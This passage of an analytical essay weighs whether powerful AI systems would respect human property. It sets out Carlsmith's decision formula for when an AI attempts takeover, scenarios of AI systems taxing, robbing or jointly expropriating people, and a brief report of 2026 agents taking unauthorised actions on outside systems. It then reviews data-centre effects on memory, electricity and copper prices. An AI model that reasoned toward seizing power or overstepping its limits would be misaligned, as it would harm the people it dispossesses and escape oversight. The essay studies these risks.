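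At first, people can still punish theft, and they will if punishment costs them less than the theft. If the AI could steal zinc worth 100, and catching and punishing it would cost 60, people would do so. The AI, foreseeing this, will buy the zinc. If catching and punishing it would cost 150, they would let the theft go. So even with a working government, the AI can get away with thefts that are too small or too well hidden to be worth pursuing.

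Next, people cannot punish the AI but can move some of their production to the territory of an equally strong rival that would take less. If the local AI takes everything, its future takings fall, so it may skim off a part instead. When people cannot flee either, the AI may tax them moderately, because people who lose everything have little reason to mine more zinc. Thompson borrows this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson's work on dictators. In both cases the AI holds back if it is patient enough:

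patience × (gain from taking everything now − gain from later thefts) ≥ gain from taking everything now − gain from taxing

Patience is the value to the AI of zinc received next year, as a fraction of the value of the same zinc received now. If taking everything yields 100 once and later thefts yield only 10 a year, while taxing yields 40 a year, the AI will tax when patience × 90 ≥ 60, meaning that next year's zinc is worth at least two-thirds as much to it as this year's.

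In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People would then refuse to mine more than they need for themselves. The AI could steal very little, so it might pay in advance for zinc that has not been mined yet. If a completed purchase is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 30, it will pay as long as zinc delivered later is worth at least 60 per cent as much to it as zinc delivered now.

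Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor flee from it. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because backups would let it live indefinitely. This argument is weaker for a system that expects a newer model to replace it within a year.

Thompson's results are more reassuring about human survival than about human property. The AI pays for what it takes only when people can punish it or withhold goods that it wants. In the other two cases it taxes them and gives nothing in return. It leaves them just enough to keep working, so they live more like serfs than like Hanson's retirees. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning would apply to an AI that enslaved people.

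### When seizing power pays

A way to compare these arguments comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he first lists what an AI system needs in order to try to take over at all. It must be able to make plans and carry them out, care about outcomes in the world, and care about them over a period long enough for the plan to succeed. Whether it then tries depends on five things:

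- how satisfied it would be with its best peaceful option
- how much it would value the world it controlled after winning
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it is to succeed
- how bad it would find a failed attempt

As a rough formula, an attempt makes sense to the AI if

chance of success × (value of winning − dislike of the means) + chance of failure × value of failing > value of the best peaceful option

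If winning is worth 100 to the AI, failing is worth nothing and the peaceful option is worth 60, it will try once its chance of success passes 60 per cent. If failure is instead worth −100, it needs a chance above 80 per cent. If failure is worth nothing but the peaceful option is worth 95, it needs a chance above 95 per cent. In this formula, property rights deter the AI by making the peaceful option more valuable and by giving the AI something to lose.

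Carlsmith uses the framework to show how much the best-known arguments for AI takeover depend on takeover being very easy. If success is certain, an AI does not have to weigh the risk of failure, so any system that would gain even slightly will try. Bostrom imagined an AI that was told to make at least one paperclip and took over the world to be sure it had done so. The attempt would look foolish if it carried even a 1 per cent risk that someone would destroy the paperclip. An AI with many routes to power could also choose one that avoided whatever it disliked doing, but if it had only a few, training it to dislike deception or killing could be enough to stop it.

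One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that peaceful accumulation would usually be better than war even for AI systems that did not share human values, because war is wasteful and can fail, other AI systems would fight back, and each side would probably include both people and machines. Another replied that the classic argument assumes a very easy takeover, not a wasteful or risky one. A third expected AI systems to put almost no value on any peaceful option that people could offer, and to choose plans that looked harmless while shifting the balance of power in their favour.

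### An agreement to rob only people

AI systems' fear of being robbed next protects people only if those systems think that robbing people makes robbery among AI systems more likely. They could instead agree to respect only each other's property. Assadi takes this objection seriously, along with two related ones: that a single system might outgrow all the others, and that AI systems might coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rights.

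A single dominant system would have no other owners to worry about. Assadi puts the chance of an explosion in software progress, which could create such a system, at 5 to 10 per cent. An explosion would require each doubling of research effort to more than double the efficiency of AI software. He thinks the odds are about even that this has been true recently, but computing power and data were also growing during that time. During an explosion, developers would have no time to build many more chips, and AI systems would have to produce their own data.

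Assadi argues that perfectly rational parties can still fail to agree, because each hides its real strength and cannot guarantee that it will keep a deal later. AI systems could show each other their inner workings, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the systems themselves. They could also build another AI together to enforce a treaty, but one party might hide a back door in it.

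These are good reasons to doubt that AI systems would act as one, but they could rob people without perfect coordination. They would need only a simple rule, to take from humans but not from one another, and each could see whether the others were keeping it. In 1884 and 1885, European powers that distrusted one another met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory. No African government took part, and the property of those powers' citizens at home was no less secure afterwards.

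Assadi mainly answers that there is no obvious reason for people to be on one side and AI systems on the other. If machines enter the economy gradually, each person or firm will depend on some AI systems and compete with others, so alliances will include both. He also thinks that denying AI systems rights would create the division he wants to avoid, and he notes that slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people. In 1804, after Haiti's successful revolt, its ruler Dessalines ordered the killing of the French there.

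This argument is convincing for the years when people still run firms or do valuable work in them. It is weaker for full automation, which Assadi says his argument also covers. He grants that many alliances might by then consist only of AI systems. People who merely owned things would add little strength to any alliance.

### Owners with nothing to sell and little to steal

Full automation also undermines the AI's reason for leaving people some zinc in Thompson's model, which is that they will mine less if it takes everything. If machines could run the mine just as well, the AI could seize it and still collect 100 a year. The condition for taxing would then be patience × 0 ≥ 60, which is false however patient the AI is. A patient AI would have even more reason to seize the mine, since it would value all the later years of output.

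Thompson replies that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc. Salib and Goldstein also rely on comparative advantage, which stops protecting people once computing power is cheap. Retirees who live on rent or dividends are even more exposed, because whoever takes their land or shares can collect the income without them.

Perhaps people would own too little for AI systems to gain by robbing them. In another comment on Carlsmith's essay, the reader who thought war wasteful argued that as takeover gets easier, its benefits can also shrink relative to compromise. If taking people's property cost AI systems 0.5 per cent of all wealth, they would gain if people owned 1 per cent but lose if people owned only 0.1 per cent.

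But the cost of taking human property might fall as the human share shrinks, because robbing a small and helpless group takes less force and alarms fewer other owners. If the cost fell to 0.01 per cent, even a share of 0.1 per cent would be worth taking. So the safety of a small share depends on whether the cost of taking it falls faster than the share, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

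Respecting human property would also have costs. People's farms and cities might occupy good sites for power stations, and someone would have to pay for the courts and police that protected their titles. An AI system that objected to theft in itself would accept these costs, as most people do. If a system had no such objection, people would need other AI systems that owned property to keep treating an attack on human property as a threat to their own.

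### Weak owners in history

Assadi uses history to argue that strong groups seldom take everything from weak ones. The British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, and even the Mongols and the Spanish conquerors left some property alone. Today, a man who sells ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon, which is far better organised. But he is safe mainly because the same state rules them both and would punish Amazon for taking his property, so his example is much less reassuring about AI systems that no state could punish.

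Assadi finds Tasmania the hardest case to reconcile with his view. British settlers arrived there in the early nineteenth century, killed much of the Aboriginal population in a colonial war and exiled most survivors to a small island. He attributes this to the extreme gap between the two societies, and says that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. That explanation is doubtful, because a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled among them and persuaded many survivors to leave, and in 1846 exiles on the island petitioned Queen Victoria. The community also has living descendants, although Assadi describes it as having died out.

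A simpler explanation is that the settlers wanted the land for grazing and had little use for the people on it. In India the British needed farmers, whose land taxes paid for much of the colonial government. If so, the comparison supports Thompson's model more than Assadi's argument, and full automation would put people closer to the position of the Tasmanians.

The Cherokees are probably the most worrying example, because they had done much of what Assadi recommends. They had treaties with the United States, took up settled farming, adopted a written constitution in 1827 and won the support of the Supreme Court in 1832. The American government still forced most of them off their land in the 1830s. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, since other tribes stopped trusting American promises and the wars that followed were expensive. He may be right, but those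 costs did not prevent the removal. If robbing one group made every owner afraid, one would also expect white Americans to have lost faith in their own property rights, and they did not.

Portugal's treatment of merchants of Jewish descent fits Assadi's mechanism better. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer, who says the Inquisition took all its victims' assets and used them to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese trader, because they could not recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. Robbing a minority therefore damaged trade in general, as Assadi predicts, but Emmer says the king and the nobility could do little to stop the Church.

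Groups without political power sometimes keep their property for a long time. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship often cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless. These groups bring business that the country wants, and many could take it elsewhere. The historical owners who fared best mostly had useful work, the ability to leave, or a third party willing to defend them. People living on investments in a fully automated economy might have none of these.

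There is little evidence from AI systems themselves. In 2026 AI agents took unauthorised actions on outside organisations' computer systems, which shows that agents do not always respect limits people set. But those agents had no property to lose, and people could still shut them down, so the incidents are poor evidence of whether much stronger systems that owned property would respect other owners' property.

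## Whether AI is already outbidding other buyers for scarce inputs

The companies that build AI are already spending heavily on chips, power and building sites. People own these companies, so AI systems aren't buying these inputs for themselves. But the purchases are the closest evidence so far on whether demand from AI raises prices for everyone else.

### How much the companies buy

The world invested $565 billion in data centres in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), a summary of the latest yearly outlook from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The agency expects another $4 trillion by 2030, counting buildings, chips and power equipment. Five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on developing oil and gas production, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

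These sums far exceed OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales. The IEA notes that data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can pay for themselves, so they also rely on lenders and outside investors. So in 2026 people's savings still pay for many of the purchases, and those purchases would shrink if investors lost confidence.

Data centres, which run ordinary cloud services as well as AI, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). That was about 1.7 per cent of world consumption, which was 28,600 terawatt-hours according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026). IEA projected that data centres would use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3 per cent of world use, and its November outlook raised the projection to 1,000.

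Data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The increase, roughly 70 terawatt-hours, was a twelfth of the growth in world demand. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings added more, as Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports. AI is therefore still a small buyer of electricity worldwide, so any outbidding has to show up in particular places or products.

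### What a price rise can show

In ordinary growth, a jump in demand for something usually raises its price because producers need time to build. The high price makes building worthwhile, and once the new factories open, the price falls back, so buyers who had to wait lose out only temporarily. Korinek's argument that people could be priced out depends on a price that keeps rising because nobody can produce more.

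Suppose demand for a product doubles and its price rises from $10 to $40. If a new factory can make it for $12, the price should fall to about $12 within a few years. But if the product is building land beside a particular substation, no new supply can bring the price down, and the next doubling of demand raises it again.

The price must also rise faster than the incomes of the people who need the product, since a family whose income triples can still afford an electricity bill that doubles.

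### Memory chips

Memory is the clearest case of AI buyers outbidding others. DRAM is the working memory in phones, laptops and servers, and AI chips need a fast, stacked kind of it. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 45 to 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expected a further rise of 55 to 60 per cent in the following quarter, which would more than double the price over the two quarters.

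In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM makers earned nearly $200 billion in revenue, 369 per cent more than a year earlier, while shipping only about 4 per cent more memory, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about four and a half times as high as a year earlier, though part of that increase reflects a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

These figures come from market-research firms, which attribute the rise mainly to AI servers. That is plausible, but it is not an official or peer-reviewed estimate. The IEA confirms a shortage of the memory that AI chips use and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

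Total shipments were almost flat, so more memory for servers meant less for other buyers. For example, if servers took 40 of 100 chips in 2025 and 55 of 104 a year later, everyone else's supply would fall from 60 chips to 49. TrendForce describes this kind of squeeze in 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*. Smartphone makers are cutting production as memory gets more expensive, and laptop brands are fitting smaller drives. Makers of televisions and set-top boxes, whose profit margins are thin, buy as little as they can. Supplies for personal computers may shrink in 2027.

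AI companies are also paying more. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory and flash storage will take 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while total capital spending grows by 98 per cent and then by 50 per cent. If the companies spent 100 in 2025, they would spend 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, but the amount left after paying for memory and flash storage would fall from 105 to 95. If the forecast is right, much of the investment boom is a transfer to the shareholders of a few memory makers, and the growth in total spending overstates how fast the AI industry is physically growing.

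Supply has responded slowly. Manufacturers have moved production towards servers, which eases the shortage only for AI companies. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect the leading makers to cut DRAM supply by 30 to 50 per cent for two or three quarters. That would be an extraordinary cut, and the sources are unnamed. If the claim is true, the makers are holding back chips they could sell, so the problem is weak competition rather than an input whose supply is fixed.

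DRAM price rises are getting smaller. TrendForce expects a rise of 10 to 15 per cent in the last quarter of 2026, and its quarterly forecasts for 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), imply that prices will end that year between 8 and 31 per cent higher than they started it. The research firm Counterpoint expects prices to level off around the middle of 2027. Neither firm expects prices to come back down, so the ordinary-growth explanation hasn't yet passed its test. It remains the more likely one, because companies can build more memory factories.

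### Electricity and grid capacity

The best official evidence on electricity comes from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 American states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available in a future year in return for a fixed payment per megawatt per day. The figures below come from its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), and "reserve" in them means spare capacity above expected peak demand.

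| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Reserve bought | Reserve PJM wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The price rose elevenfold. A household with 3 kilowatts of peak demand would pay about $32 a year at the lowest of these prices and $356 at the latest, if its supplier passed on the whole charge. Part of the first jump came from a change in how PJM counts the capacity of power stations, not from demand. The last three prices would have been higher without a cap. Phillips reports in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that PJM's simulation without the cap gives $554.72 for 2028/29.

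Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that watches PJM's markets, attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost and 46 per cent of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). Phillips advises caution, since the $6.3 billion was preliminary and the firm's head, Joseph Bowring, has argued for a separate auction for data centres. But PJM also blamed an earlier shortfall on a surge in data-centre demand and on supply-chain trouble. Staff of New Jersey's utility regulator concluded that data centres are the main cause of the region's current risk of running short, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026).

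Other customers pay most of the cost, because everyone in an auction like this pays the same price. Suppose existing customers need 90 units of capacity at $30 each, and new data centres then need another 10, which pushes the price to $300. The data centres pay $3,000, while the existing customers' bill rises from $2,700 to $27,000. Most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing power stations.

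Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20 per cent in 2025, though data centres caused only part of that. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion that year, up 54 per cent, according to Utility Dive (2026). Capacity payments made up about a third of the increase and the electricity itself nearly three-fifths. The price of electricity depends on fuel as well as demand.

Outside PJM the evidence is much weaker. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy report, finds that large rate rises have coincided with falling demand, and says Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found much the same everywhere except PJM. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average rise in retail rates after a county got its first data centre. The IEA's explanation is that a steady new customer spreads fixed costs over more sales where a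 grid has spare capacity, but makes expensive investment necessary where capacity is tight.

So PJM is the case that matters for the pricing-out argument, and there high prices have brought very little new supply. The latest auction bought 525 megawatts from new or upgraded power stations and still fell 6,831 megawatts short. PJM expects thinner reserves and more risk, not necessarily blackouts. Lahvis and colleagues give several reasons for the weak response:

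- Developers struggle to get permits, sites and equipment.
- Each auction guarantees a price for only one year, while a power station needs decades to pay off.
- Investors don't know how many of the planned data centres will appear, or what the auction rules will be.

Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas plants on data-centre sites by 2030, mostly in the United States. PJM wants to buy the 6,831 megawatts it is short of on 15-year contracts. Federal regulators accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it until February 2027.

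A high price, little new supply and a lasting shortfall look much like the condition that the pricing-out argument needs. But permits, auction rules and turbine queues are obstacles that people can remove, unlike a shortage of land. That difference may still matter little to a household that pays higher bills for ten years.

### Land and water

There is much less evidence on land and water, and no good estimate of how AI has affected the price of either. Texas does not have complete figures for how much water its data centres use. In September 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the state's water board to enforce its reporting rules, pursue operators who had failed to report, and audit consumption, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). Water prices would be a poor guide to AI's effect anyway, because utilities usually charge fixed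 rates and a shortage tends to lead to restrictions or refused connections before it raises bills.

Data centres occupy very little land, but their power supply could occupy more. A hectare of solar panels produces very roughly a gigawatt-hour a year, so the 1,000 terawatt-hours expected for 2030 would take about a million hectares, or 0.06 per cent of the world's cropland. If data centres' electricity use kept doubling every five years, and all of it came from solar panels on farmland, they would need a tenth of the world's cropland by the late 2060s, or by about 2037 if use doubled every year. AI isn't pricing anyone out of food today, and when it could do so depends almost entirely on how fast its electricity use grows.

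Sites with a good grid connection are already scarce in some places. Asianet Newsable reports that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than their grids can support. Statewide average farmland prices would not reflect what such sites sell for, because the sites are a tiny share of the land.

### Copper

Copper averaged a little over $9,000 a tonne in 2024 and first passed $13,000 in January 2026. AI is only one of many explanations. Accidents had closed parts of large mines, American buyers had stocked up in case of tariffs, and electric cars and power grids also use a lot of copper.

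AI's share of copper demand is probably small. The capacity of the 93 AI data centres that the IEA tracks grew tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts, an average increase of a little under 8 gigawatts a year. If each new megawatt took 30 tonnes of copper, this growth used about 230,000 tonnes a year, less than 1 per cent of the roughly 27 million tonnes the world consumes. Even if ordinary data centres and new power lines tripled that amount, it would stay under 3 per cent.

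New copper mines often take more than ten years to open, so copper supply responds more slowly than memory supply. But recycled metal can fill part of the gap, and aluminium can replace copper in many cables. Nobody has convincingly shown that a buyer of AI's size has raised the price of copper.

### Limits on what data centres may buy

Governments have started to restrict these purchases. On 3 August 2026 Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre applying to join the main Texas grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by pausing its study of large new customers, and stopped approving connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott also halted their environmental permits.

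The permit halt lasted eight weeks. Rains (2026) reports in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that the state was reviewing permits again by 16 November. The grid pause lasted longer, and no public notice had lifted it by 28 November, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT's audit reports were due on 10 December.

The pause probably blocked less than it seems. Applicants had asked for more than 474 gigawatts, about five times Texas's record demand, but many projects were speculative. The state's chief utility regulator said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." In September ERCOT put 66 gigawatts of projects in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from the study. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) also suggests that the order may not cover projects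 outside ERCOT's region or projects that run entirely on their own power plants.

The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, also voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* (2026). Such local bans may move the buildings to another county without changing total demand much.

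Rules on who pays may matter more in the long run. A draft contract that Texas published in November would make large customers pay the full cost of their connection to the grid, plus a minimum bill based on the demand they sign up for. Maryland's consumer advocate complains that PJM's rules charge the state's customers about $1.6 billion over ten years for power lines that serve data centres, few of which are in Maryland. In October, PJM proposed dividing the cost of its 15-year contracts according to where large customers are growing.

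Data centres would still raise the price of capacity for everyone else if they paid for their own power lines, as in the $30 example. To prevent that, a regulator would have to keep them out of the common auction or make them bring their own power stations. In November, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the demand forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

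### Which statistics to watch

AI companies buy a large share of the world's memory chips, which factories can make more of, but only a tiny share of its copper and land, which are much harder to expand. The pricing-out argument depends on a large buyer facing a fixed supply, and so far only the PJM electricity market comes close to that. The evidence shows that AI companies can outbid phone makers and raise households' electricity bills within two years, but not that these effects last or would spread to food and housing.

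A few statistics would help to settle this over the next several years:

- DRAM prices and shipments in 2028, when new factories should be adding supply. If shipments grow quickly and prices still don't fall, the ordinary-growth explanation is in trouble.
- The amount of new generating capacity in each PJM auction, compared with the shortfall. The price says little while a cap holds it down.
- Electricity bills and farmland rents as a fraction of local wages, in counties with many data centres and in similar counties without them.
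- Data centres' share of world electricity. The IEA expects about 3 per cent in 2030, and a much higher figure would bring forward the date at which they compete for farmland.
- Water use at each site, once Texas has enforced its reporting rules.
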